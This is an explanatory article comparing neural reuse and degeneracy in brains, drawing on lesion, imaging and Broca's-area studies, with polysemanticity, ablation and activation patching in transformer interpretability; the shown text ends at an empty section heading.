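# Neural reuse and degeneracy in brains, and what they imply for polysemantic neurons and shared circuits in transformers

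## In what ways can parts and functions fail to match one to one?

Neural reuse and degeneracy are two ways in which the parts of a brain can fail to match its functions one to one. In neural reuse, the same neural circuit serves several cognitive purposes, often without losing its original one. In degeneracy, structurally different parts can perform the same function or produce the same output. Researchers who study the internals of artificial neural networks have found similar patterns, along with a troublesome third, in which a single "polysemantic" neuron responds to several unrelated features of its input. Most of this newer work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

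These findings conflict with an old expectation that parts and functions match one to one. Localization, the assignment of a function to a particular part of a system, took its modern form from studies of nineteenth-century patients with brain damage. Paul Broca described a man who permanently lost almost all ability to produce language after damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus (a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe), though his understanding stayed largely intact. Other patients, typically with damage to the left superior temporal gyrus, spoke fluently but incoherently and had trouble understanding speech. Carl Wernicke combined such cases into a model in which the two regions do different jobs and are connected by a bundle of fibres. According to *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022), this effectively ended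 the search for whole faculties, such as language, in single spots. Wernicke instead localized simpler processes and explained the faculty as the result of their interaction.

Karl Lashley removed various parts of rat brains and concluded that function depended on how much cortex he had removed, regardless of its location. He called the capacity of intact cortex to take over from an injured region equipotentiality. *From Action to Cognition* traces neural reuse back to this dispute between those who assigned functions to specific brain regions and their opponents.

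Whether a brain region has one function or many depends on what counts as a function. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) give the example of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Researchers have tied it to episodic memory, novelty detection, spatial navigation, imagining scenes and creative thinking. These are purposes, and the hippocampus may serve them all by performing a single operation that nobody observes directly. Writers on neural reuse call the operation a local circuit performs its working, and each purpose the operation serves a use. A region with one working and thirty uses is highly specialised if judged by its working, but hardly specialised if judged by its uses.

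### Lesions, stimulation and subtraction

The oldest evidence comes from brain damage. After surgeons removed part of the medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, from the patient H.M., he had severe trouble forming new memories, and Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring them. Lesions still serve as a benchmark for other methods because they allow inferences from cause to effect. But researchers can't control what was wrong with a patient's brain before the damage, and the brain adapts afterwards. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* also points out that if damage to X impairs Y, this shows that damaging X is enough to impair Y, but not whether damage somewhere else would impair Y too.

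Neuropsychologists therefore value double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one behaviour but spares another, while damage to a different region does the reverse. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, point out that this pattern still relies on one lesion at a time, so it misses whatever single lesions miss.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation allows something similar in healthy volunteers. It sends magnetic pulses through the skull, which can briefly impair a patch of cortex or, under other protocols, make it more excitable, while the experimenter measures performance. This gives better control than a stroke does, but the pulses are not very focused, they reach only some regions, and the measured effect is often small, such as a change in reaction time. Brief and lasting interventions also don't always have the same effect.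 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the zebra finch, in which briefly silencing one of the song regions disrupts singing at once, whereas destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution.

Imaging works in the other direction, from behaviour to brain. Positron emission tomography (PET) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) show where activity changes while a person does something. Much of the brain is active during any task, so researchers compare two tasks that differ in one mental step and subtract the activity in one from that in the other. In 1988, Petersen and colleagues gave people single words to take in passively, repeat, or answer with a fitting verb, such as "eat" for "cake". *A review and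 synthesis of the first 20 years of PET* reports that they used the differences to place visual word forms in the left extrastriate cortex, semantic associations in the left ventral prefrontal cortex and response selection in the anterior cingulate.

Subtraction assumes "pure insertion", meaning that a mental step can be added to a task without altering the steps already there. Genon and colleagues note that critics have questioned this, for instance because the harder task usually demands more attention as well. Part of the 1988 map has not held up either. An earlier neurological model had put semantic associations at the other end of the language area, in inferior parietal cortex. One plausible reading of the PET result is that the left inferior frontal gyrus stores semantic knowledge, which *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* rates as unlikely.

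Researchers at first hoped that lesion studies and imaging would complement each other, with lesions identifying the regions necessary for a task and imaging the regions sufficient for it. Degeneracy undermined this hope, because if a person can reach the same result through different systems, removing one may not impair performance, and there may be no region that is both necessary and sufficient for any behaviour. Genon and colleagues write of "a conceptual mourning" in the field.

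### The parts of a transformer and the matching experiments

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its structure in a way that most later work has adopted. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Layers then process these vectors in order, each adding its result to what was there before. This running sum is called the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream, which does no processing itself. At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

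Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head reads information from the stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another, and the heads' outputs add up. An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple non-linear function to get one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed contribution to the stream, scaled by its activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task.

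Early observations went against the network version of "one region, one function", in which each neuron represents exactly one feature, or property of the input. If neurons did work this way, understanding a network would be "as tractable as characterizing all neurons and their connections" (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). But in ResNet50, a network that classifies images, Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, an example that *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as typical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes attention heads as polysemantic too.

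Experiments on transformers resemble those on brains, except that the experimenter can reach every part. Recording activations over many inputs is like imaging, or more closely, like having an electrode in every cell. Ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes, is like a lesion. Unlike a neurologist, the experimenter can undo it a second later and rerun the same network on the same input. The experimenter can neutralise a component by overwriting its output with zeros, its average over a dataset, or the value it takes on some other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for using the value from another input, which is that zeros and averages push the network into states it would never reach in ordinary running.

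Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input, which is not really possible in brains. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. Then she runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and checks whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component locates the parts that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that handle English grammar, because both prompts are in English.

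The direction of patching affects which components an experiment finds. Pasting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") shows which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Pasting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. If C needs only one of the two, noising A does nothing because B is still there, while denoising A is enough to restore the behaviour. An experimenter who only uses noising will therefore overlook both components when either one is enough, and according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most work on finding circuits uses noising.

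### Component reuse, degeneracy and polysemanticity

Component reuse occurs when one network component performs the same operation in the circuits for different tasks. It corresponds to a brain circuit that has one working (the operation it performs) and several uses. A component that appears in two circuits doesn't necessarily qualify, because it might do different things in each.

Degeneracy means that several parts can perform the same function. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, give the example of lifting a cup, which a person can still do with one hand if the other is injured. Redundancy is the narrower case in which the parts are interchangeable duplicates. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) defines it as the case where no part does anything that the others do not. Machine-learning papers also use "degenerate" in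 a different sense. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a network is degenerate when many different settings of its parameters implement the same function. This sense concerns the space of possible networks, so a network can be degenerate without containing two parts that can stand in for each other.

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, and accepting it doesn't require accepting any particular explanation, such as the popular one that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The observation does depend on someone judging the features to be unrelated. A neuron that fires on wet leaves and banana skins looks polysemantic to an observer who hasn't noticed that both are slippery.

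### A toy system with four components and three tasks

A small invented system shows that each of the three can occur without the other two. Like a very simple transformer, it has components that add points to possible next words, and the word with the highest total is the answer. A tie counts as a failure.

In the owner task, the system has to complete "Ana from Oslo owns the lamp. The lamp belongs to" with "Ana". In the city task, it has to complete "The lamp is from Oslo. The lamp comes from" with "Oslo". In the counting task, it has to follow "Three, four," with "five".

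The four components are these:

- The copying head finds every name in the text and gives it 2 points.
- The mixed neuron fires on verbs of owning and also on number words. When it fires, every personal name gets 1 point.
- The counting head finds the last number word and gives its successor 2 points.
- The phrase layer holds a stock of familiar phrases and gives 2 points to the word that finishes one, such as "five" after "three, four".

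In the owner task, the copying head gives 2 points each to "Ana" and "Oslo", the mixed neuron adds 1 to "Ana", and "Ana" wins by 3 to 2. In the city task, "Oslo" gets 2 points and has no competitor. In the counting task, "five" gets 2 points from the counting head and 2 from the phrase layer. The number words also make the mixed neuron fire in this task. It adds a point to every personal name, but this doesn't change the result.

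The copying head is reused, since it does one job for two tasks. That job has a single description, and nothing can replace the head. The mixed neuron is polysemantic but not reused, because only the owner task depends on it, and it has no substitute. The counting head and the phrase layer are degenerate with respect to the counting task, and each has one intelligible job. They are not duplicates, because the counting head could continue "forty-one, forty-two", which is not a stock phrase, and the phrase layer could finish "ready, steady", which contains no numbers.

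| | Recording | Removing one component | Removing two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head (component reuse) | Active in the owner and city tasks | Owner and city tasks both fail | Same two failures when the counting head goes as well |
| Mixed neuron (polysemanticity) | Active in the owner and counting tasks | Only the owner task fails | Counting still works when the counting head or the phrase layer goes as well |
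| Counting head and phrase layer (degeneracy) | Both active in the counting task | Nothing fails, whichever of them goes | Counting fails when both go |

No single column is enough to show what each part does. The copying head and the mixed neuron look alike if we look only at recordings, since each is active in two of the three tasks. The counting head and the phrase layer seem uninvolved in counting when judged from single ablations alone.

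Someone who mistakes polysemanticity for reuse will see the mixed neuron active during both owning and counting, and will look for a shared operation that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake is to treat the copying head as a mixture of an owner function and a city function, and so miss that it simply copies in both cases.

The mixed neuron is active in the counting task but doesn't contribute to it, so counting survives its removal. Someone who confuses polysemanticity with degeneracy may wrongly conclude that another component compensated for the loss. The counting head is also active and dispensable, and only removing the phrase layer as well shows which of the two contributed to counting.

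Confusing reuse with degeneracy leads to backwards predictions about damage. Losing a reused component disrupts several functions at once, but losing one of two degenerate components disrupts none as long as the other still works.

The toy makes it easier than usual to tell the mixed neuron from the copying head. If the phrase layer were missing and the counting head worked only while the mixed neuron was on, removing the neuron would break both the owner task and the counting task, and the table would no longer distinguish it from the copying head. Patching still would. When the copying head's output from a run on "The lamp is from Lima. The lamp comes from" is pasted into the owner task, the answer becomes "Lima", because the head outputs whatever name it found in either task. The neuron behaves differently. Changing "owns" to "sees" in the owner prompt turns it off, and "Ana" ties with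 "Oslo". Pasting in the neuron's activation from "Three, four," makes "Ana" win again, although the counting prompt has nothing to do with ownership, because the neuron outputs a single number that is the same for both of its causes.

Every neuron does the same arithmetic on all its inputs, so if the same arithmetic counted as the same operation, every neuron active in two circuits would be reused by definition. A better criterion is whether one description, written in advance, predicts what the component will do in a task nobody has tried yet. "Gives points to names in the text" meets this criterion. The mixed neuron's description doesn't, because it is a list to which each new behavior has to be added. Meeting the criterion is a matter of degree, and real components will often fall in the middle.

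### What the same tests do in real systems

An ablation shows that a component matters but not what it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) stresses this limit for heads with several functions. If the experimenter had tried only the owner task on the toy system, she would have called the copying head the owner head. Jonas and Kording (2017) deliberately demonstrated this error in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the chip of an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Calling one of these last a Donkey Kong transistor would be a mistake, because the transistors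 implement simple functions such as adding, and none of them is specific to a game.

Double ablation has a counterpart in animal experiments. Before a delayed movement, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a motor area of the mouse's frontal cortex, show preparatory activity that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, the activity pattern recovered rapidly once the silencing ended, but when they silenced it in both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have established.

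A second ablation can also repair the damage from the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders, where it averaged 337 points against 148 for random play, and then lesioned every neuron and every connection. The most damaging single lesion was to a connection from one neuron back to itself. Yet removing that whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. The neuron represented the choice "no action", and the loop kept its activity low. Without the loop, input from another neuron raised its activity and the player froze. Cutting that input as well restored performance. The Sprague effect is an example in brains, where a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by a first. In these cases, a single lesion makes a part look indispensable when it only restrains another part, whereas in degeneracy a single lesion makes useful parts look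 idle.

Testing all pairs soon takes a lot of compute. A network with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of them, and a function may have more than two supports. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a shortcut: it removes one component and looks for others whose removal then has more effect than it did before, which suggests they are backups. Another approach is to remove a whole circuit and search the rest of the network for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in four models, for circuits that handle whether a word refers to something living. After the removal, the same procedure found almost nothing that could do the task. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit in these models, but the search would have missed a backup spread thinly over a much larger set of connections, or one that appears only on different data.

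## How strong is the evidence that one brain region serves many functions?

Broca's area, which neurologists have tied to speech since the nineteenth century, also becomes active when people prepare a movement, imitate an action or listen to music. Examples like this are easy to collect, but they can't show whether such regions are typical. In *Neural reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson tried to find out by treating the published imaging literature as one large data set. He tested three predictions of his own theory, the massive redeployment hypothesis, which starts from the premise that evolution will often favour combining existing circuits in new ways over developing new ones.

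### The three predictions

If the hypothesis is right, a typical brain region should serve many kinds of task. Anderson analyzed 1,469 fMRI experiments that used the subtraction method, each in one of eleven domains: carrying out actions, inhibiting them, observing them, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. He divided the cortex into 66 regions and counted a region as active in a domain if at least one experiment in that domain had found activity there. The average region was active in nine of the eleven domains. Only the left frontal pole was active in just one domain, memory.

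Dividing the brain into only 66 regions could exaggerate reuse, because a large region will include activity from almost every domain. Anderson therefore repeated the count with 998 regions of about 1.5 square centimetres each. The average fell to 4.32 domains, but of the 968 regions that were active at all, 889 (92%) were active in two or more domains. Of the 196 small regions that no perception or action task activated, 143 were still active in at least two of the six remaining domains. That result counts against theories that the brain reuses only its sensory and motor circuits, for instance by using the circuits that move the leg to help understand the word "kick".

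Both averages depend on how much data there is per region. The analysis includes 10,701 activations, about 11 for each small region and about 160 for each large one. A region with only four recorded activations can't show activity in five domains, so the average of 4.32 may be too low. It may also be too high, because a single misplaced or spurious activation is enough to add a domain. If 11 activations fell at random into eleven equally common domains, they would cover about seven on average. The real figure is well below that, although the random figure would also be lower if the domains were unequal in size. If the reported locations are accurate, the count rules out a cortex made mostly of single-domain regions, but many regions could still have strong preferences.

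Anderson also predicted that older brain regions should have more uses, because they have been available for reuse for longer. There is little agreement about which regions are older, so he assumed that the back of the brain is older than the front, which he calls an oversimplification. Regions further forward were active in fewer tasks (r = -0.412, p = .003). In the larger data set, they were also active in fewer domains (r = -0.312, p = .011). Position therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in the number of tasks and 10% of the variation in the number of domains. These effects are modest, but they are in the opposite direction to what would be expected on the traditional view, in which the visual areas at the back of the brain are the most specialised.

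Leftover visual activity could also explain this correlation. Most imaging tasks give participants something to look at. If the control task doesn't match the main task's visual demands exactly, the subtraction leaves some visual activity behind, and that activity appears at the back of the brain whatever domain the experiment belongs to. Anderson replies that control tasks mostly remove such activity, but this again assumes pure insertion. A sharper test would correlate diversity of use with a better measure of a region's age than its distance from the back of the head. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) scores regions of the human cortex by how much they differ from those of chimpanzees and macaques, and scores like these could be used for that test.

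The last prediction is that recent abilities should draw on more regions, spread more widely, since the existing circuits they use need not be close together. If evolution instead built a dedicated circuit for each ability, we would expect tight clusters, because long connections use more resources. Language, which is recent, was the most scattered domain, followed in order by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention.

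Most neighbouring domains in this ranking do not differ reliably. Language was significantly more scattered than visual perception, action and attention, and attention was also significantly less scattered than reasoning, memory, emotion and imagery. No other pair differed significantly. Emotion is a problem for the hypothesis, since it is hard to see why it should count as a more recent ability than attention.

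### One working, many partners

Activation counts have the same limit as recordings alone, which couldn't distinguish the toy system's copying head from its mixed neuron. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that brain regions have many uses and that each performs a single fixed operation.

Anderson bases his case for a fixed working on how widely the circuits for a new ability are scattered across the cortex. If any small patch could do any job, he argues, those circuits would stay close together to save on connections, so the patches must differ in some lasting way that limits what each is good for. This is a reasonable argument for some lasting bias, but a patch could have such a bias and still perform two or three different operations. Anderson also acknowledges other possibilities. For example, what stays fixed might be how a circuit's activity unfolds over time, with abilities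 arising when circuits with suitable dynamics become linked.

The link between number and space is a good example of what a working might be. When people judge whether a number is odd or even, they respond faster on the right for large numbers and on the left for small ones. When they try to point to the middle of a line made of nines, they err to the right, and with a line of twos they err to the left. Hubbard and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people arrange numbers along a mental line and move along it using a circuit in the left parietal lobe that also shifts attention through ordinary space. On this account, the circuit has one working, shifting focus between positions, and at least two uses.

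If different abilities share so many regions, something else must distinguish them, and Anderson looked for the difference in which regions tend to be active together. For example, language and reasoning might both use the same six regions, but region 1 might usually be active with regions 2 and 3 during language tasks and with regions 5 and 6 during reasoning tasks. Anderson found roughly this in the real data, where the domains overlapped heavily in the regions they used but each had its own pattern of co-activation. Because the analysis uses lists of activations from many separate experiments, it shows that regions tend to be active together, but not that they exchange information.

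Neural reuse rules out anatomical modules, meaning small pieces of brain that each do one high-level job, but it may not rule out looser kinds of modules. Stanley and De Brigard (2016), in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, point out that network scientists have algorithms for finding groups of regions that cooperate on something specialised, and that such groups are consistent with reuse. Anderson leaves open whether functions that share parts can be independent of each other.

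He also acknowledges that the theory is incomplete. He has compared neural reuse to reusing software components, but a program can make a new copy of a component each time it needs one, while a brain must use the same circuit. A full theory would have to explain how the circuit's several uses avoid interfering with each other, and give worked examples in which different arrangements of the same parts compute different things. In 2010 there were only tentative steps in that direction.

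### Functional fingerprints

Counting domains is a crude way to describe a region, because a region with fifty activations from language and one from vision gets the same score as a region with an even mixture of the two. Anderson recommends describing each region along many dimensions at once in his 2014 book *After Phrenology*, which he summarises in *Précis of After Phrenology* (Anderson, 2015). He had developed a way to do this with Josh Kinnison and Luiz Pessoa, called the functional fingerprint, which is a profile of how strongly a region is involved in each of a set of domains.

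Snyder and Troiani (2020), in *Behavioural profiling of autism connectivity abnormalities*, describe the calculation in the course of adapting it. The researcher collects the published activations that fall inside the region, sorts them by domain and converts the totals into proportions. This creates a problem for regions with little data, because a domain with no activations gets a proportion of zero when the truth may be that nobody has looked. The method therefore mixes each regional proportion *p* with the proportion *q* for that domain in the whole brain:

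smoothed proportion = λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q*

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of data. Suppose a region has only three activations, all from memory experiments, and memory makes up 10% of activations across the brain. If λ is 0.3 for so little data, the raw proportion for memory is 100%, but the smoothed proportion is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. With plenty of data, λ approaches 1 and the smoothed proportion approaches the raw one.

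Snyder and Troiani applied the method, with 30 domains, to areas whose connections to the rest of the brain are unusually strong or weak in people with autism. One area around the anterior cingulate was more involved than the brain as a whole in attention, memory, reasoning and social tasks. Another, in the cerebellum, was more involved in executing movements and speech. A third, at the front of the frontal lobe, was more involved only in memory, but it had no activations from the other 29 domains, so its apparent specialisation could easily reflect a shortage of data.

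A fingerprint describes a region's uses, so two regions could have similar fingerprints but work quite differently. A fingerprint is also only as accurate as the locations that go into it. The commentaries published with the précis include David Kaplan and Carl Craver's "A registration problem for functional fingerprinting". Registration, the step in which researchers align different people's brains, is where the case for reuse is most open to challenge.

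### Broca's area, one person at a time

Brains differ in shape, and the same function can be located in slightly different places in different people. An imaging study usually warps everyone's brain to fit a standard template, averages the results and publishes the coordinates of peak activity. A meta-analysis then pools these coordinates from many studies. If everyone has two small neighbouring areas, one for language and one for difficult tasks in general, and their positions vary from person to person by more than the distance between them, the pooled data will show one region active in both, even though no individual has such a region.

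The parts of the brain that respond most strongly to language vary between people. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) mapped the 20% of the brain that responded most strongly to language in each of 706 native English speakers. Even the location that appeared in the most maps was missing from about 22% of them.

The alternative is to find the areas separately in each person before asking what they do. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) did this with forty people in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. Participants read sentences and lists of made-up words, and after each they judged whether a certain word had been in it. Within each person's Broca's area, the researchers looked for two kinds of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. One kind responded more to sentences, which suggests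 language. The other responded more to made-up words, which suggests mental effort of any kind, because made-up words are harder to remember. At least 90% of participants had both kinds, lying next to each other, with effort-responsive tissue in front of and behind the language-responsive tissue.

Then they measured how each kind of tissue responded to six other tasks, each with a harder and an easier version. The table gives the difference in activity between the two versions as a percentage change in the signal. An asterisk marks a significant increase for the harder version. BA44 and BA45 are the two adjoining areas that make up Broca's area on the standard map.

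| Task | Language tissue, BA45 | Language tissue, BA44 | General tissue, BA45 | General tissue, BA44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | -0.02 | -0.004 | 0.49* | 0.22* |
| Remembering locations | -0.33 | -0.15 | 0.46* | 0.27* |
| Remembering digits | -0.04 | 0.28* | 0.11 | 0.32* |
| Suppressing a habitual response, version 1 | -0.12 | -0.04 | 0.24* | 0.31* |
| Suppressing a habitual response, version 2 | -0.20 | -0.005 | 0.49* | 0.40* |
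| Stroop task (also suppressing a habitual response) | 0.08 | 0.28* | 0.40* | 0.33* |

In BA45, harder arithmetic made no difference to the language tissue but a large difference to the tissue beside it. Averaging over the whole area would have suggested one moderately flexible region. Fedorenko's later review, *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* (2014), extends the result beyond Broca's area, reporting that only one of the brain's language regions, in the left middle frontal gyrus, responded to arithmetic, working memory or tasks like Stroop.

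This is the best argument against Anderson's count, and his re-analysis with 998 small regions doesn't fully answer it. Smaller regions help only if activations are located accurately enough to tell the regions apart. A disc of 1.5 square centimetres has a radius of about 7 millimetres, while Anderson assigned each activation to the nearest region whose centre lay within 13 millimetres. Two neighbouring islands could easily end up in the same region, or swap regions from one study to the next.

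But the same data are also good evidence for reuse. The general tissue responded to difficulty when people did arithmetic, remembered locations or suppressed habits, and the researchers located it separately in each person, so differences between people's brains can't explain the overlap. It may well perform one operation, something to do with keeping a demanding task on track, that has many uses. The researchers concluded that the cortex contains both highly specialised regions and very general ones.

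The language tissue isn't uniformly selective either. In BA44, it responded to harder digit memory and the harder Stroop condition about as strongly as it did to sentences relative to made-up words (0.28 against 0.32). Both tasks involve verbal material, so the tissue might perform some operation on words that is useful for more than reading sentences. Six tasks are also a small sample of what people can do. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open which part of Broca's area produces other responses that researchers have found there, including the response to imitation.

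A 2023 meta-analysis, *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, similarly links Broca's area both to a language-specific network in the left frontal and temporal lobes and to frontal, parietal and deeper networks that language shares with other domains. Because the method pools coordinates, it can't distinguish one region that belongs to both networks from two neighbouring regions that each belong to one. The single-person scans support the second explanation, at least in part.

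### Larger data sets in 2026

Wolna and colleagues extended the person-by-person method to 772 participants and the whole brain. They found 17 areas outside the classic language network that respond to both written and spoken language, including some near the tips of the temporal lobes, in the hippocampus and in the cerebellum. Most of these responded more to language than to a demanding test of memory for locations. All the language-selective areas together take up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter.

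Anderson found that language is the most scattered domain. The new areas are scattered too, but most of them look selective for language. So scatter isn't a reliable sign of reuse, because a widely spread network can consist of specialised parts. But the new areas' selectivity has so far been tested against only one non-linguistic task, and Anderson's claim concerns ten other domains.

In *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026) object that pooling published peaks can create overlap where there is none, because each peak stands in for a whole map and the method smooths it over the surrounding tissue. To avoid this, they used the full activation maps of 540 participants to study the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. The maps came from 36 studies, nine each on pain, pleasant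 stimuli, unpleasant stimuli and cognitive control. For every voxel, they calculated both the odds that a domain activated it and the odds that it did not. This is an advantage over an ordinary significance test, where a failure to find activity might only mean that there was too little data.

Each of the four domains had zones selective for it, and all four activated a shared zone in the upper front part of the insula on both sides. The zones in between responded to more domains the closer they were to the shared zone. The selective and shared zones appeared again in independent data from another 608 people.

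The insula thus seems to be organised much as Broca's area is, with specialised and general tissue close together, except that the transition looks gradual. That gradual transition may not exist in individual brains. Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem of peaks but still compared different people's brains in a standard space, and different people supplied the data for each domain. If the borders between sharply separate zones vary from person to person, a group map will show a smooth gradient between them. Kwon and colleagues add that a single voxel probably contains a mixture of neurons, so a voxel that responds to everything need not contain any neuron that does.

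### Whether the activity matters

All the imaging evidence is weakened by the fact that a region can be active in a task without contributing to it, like the mixed neuron during counting. Some evidence for reuse avoids this problem. In 2003, Roux and colleagues reported that electrical stimulation of one site in the left angular gyrus, at the back of the parietal lobe, disrupted both arithmetic and people's awareness of their own fingers. In 2005, Rusconi and colleagues used magnetic pulses over the left angular gyrus to disrupt both comparing magnitudes and telling fingers apart. Anderson thinks a circuit for the fingers has acquired a second use in arithmetic. The results make it unlikely that the shared activity is a by-product, but magnetic stimulation is imprecise and could have affected two neighbouring circuits.

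Critics can point to neuropsychological patients who lose one ability and keep the rest, which seems to require a dedicated region. Anderson answers that computer simulations have produced such selective deficits in systems without modules, and that many of the famous patients had several problems, one of which was just the most obvious.

The clearest cases come from the worm *C. elegans*, because researchers can identify the same neuron in every animal and don't have to align different brains. *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) describes a pair of neurons called ASH that detect harmful stimuli. They can make the worm flee, but they can also make it join other worms in a feeding group. The second behaviour depends on whether ASH is effectively connected to another pair of neurons, called RMG, and a single gene can break that connection while leaving the escape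 response intact. Anderson thinks regions of the cortex work similarly, keeping their properties while changing which other regions they work with. The worm shows that nervous systems can work this way, but not that human cortex does so routinely.

### Reasoning backwards from a region

Researchers often see activity in a region during a task and infer that the task involves the mental process they associate with that region. Reuse undermines this reverse inference. Suppose a region is active in 80% of language experiments and 20% of other experiments, and that before the scan a task was as likely as not to involve language. By Bayes' rule, activity in the region raises the probability that the task involves language from 50% to 80%. If the region is active in 60% of the other experiments, the probability rises only to 57%. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting the domains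 in which a region is active, because they also need the rates of activation.

The usual safeguard is to reason forwards, from function to activation. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* uses BrainMap, a database in which every experiment carries standard labels for the functions it isolates. For each region and label, the method tests whether experiments with that label activate the region more often than experiments in general do. The resulting associations are defensible, but they still describe the region's uses in the experimenters' vocabulary. Automatically built databases lose more information. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity* (2025) draws on Neurosynth, which matches frequent words in over 14,000 papers with the reported coordinates, and notes that Neurosynth doesn't distinguish regions whose activity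 rises from regions whose activity falls.

Anderson objects to this vocabulary because vision researchers assign visual functions to a region, memory researchers assign memory functions to it, and none of them is likely to identify its working. Genon and colleagues recommend reversing the usual procedure by fixing the region first and treating the behaviours as the unknown. Together with the lesson of Broca's area, this suggests testing directly how common reuse is by locating small regions separately in each person, then scanning the same person on tasks from all eleven of Anderson's domains. Fedorenko and colleagues did part of this in 2012, when each participant did the reading task and at least one of the other six.

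## Are faces recognised by a dedicated region or by a distributed pattern?

Broca's area was split into two kinds of tissue by finding a region in each person before testing it. The same method had already produced a famous result about faces. *The Fusiform Face Area* (Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun, 1997) reported scans of 15 people looking at faces and at assorted common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the temporal lobe, was significantly more active for faces. The researchers then ran new tests on that patch alone.

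Kanwisher and colleagues ran further tests to rule out other explanations for why the patch now known as the fusiform face area responds more to faces than to objects. Faces might attract more attention, the patch might respond to anything alive or human, or it might help people tell apart members of the same category, as we usually do with faces but not with objects. In five people, the patch responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions of them, and more to faces than to houses. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, which are also human and alive. This difference remained when people had to judge whether each picture matched the one before, a task that demands attention and fine distinctions for both hands and faces. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that the patch is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

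Other groups also found small regions that responded specifically to faces. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, compared faces with flowers. Flowers activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain when shown among meaningless pictures, but not when shown among other objects. Only a smaller region, mostly in the right hemisphere, responded specifically to faces. Allison, Ginter and colleagues, in *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, had recorded from electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex of 24 patients. At small sites in the fusiform and inferior temporal gyri, faces evoked a negative voltage that scrambled faces, cars and butterflies did not. The position of these sites varied between patients.

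The area may still be specialised for something other than faces. Anderson notes that it also responds to cars, birds and other stimuli, and that its real function is still debated. One rival account is that the area serves expert recognition of individuals in any category, and that most people are experts only on faces. Researchers have tested this by training people to recognise invented objects called "Greebles" and checking whether the area starts to respond to them. Either account would make the area dedicated to one kind of job, and both are still under discussion, according to *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* (2023).

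### Reading the whole pattern

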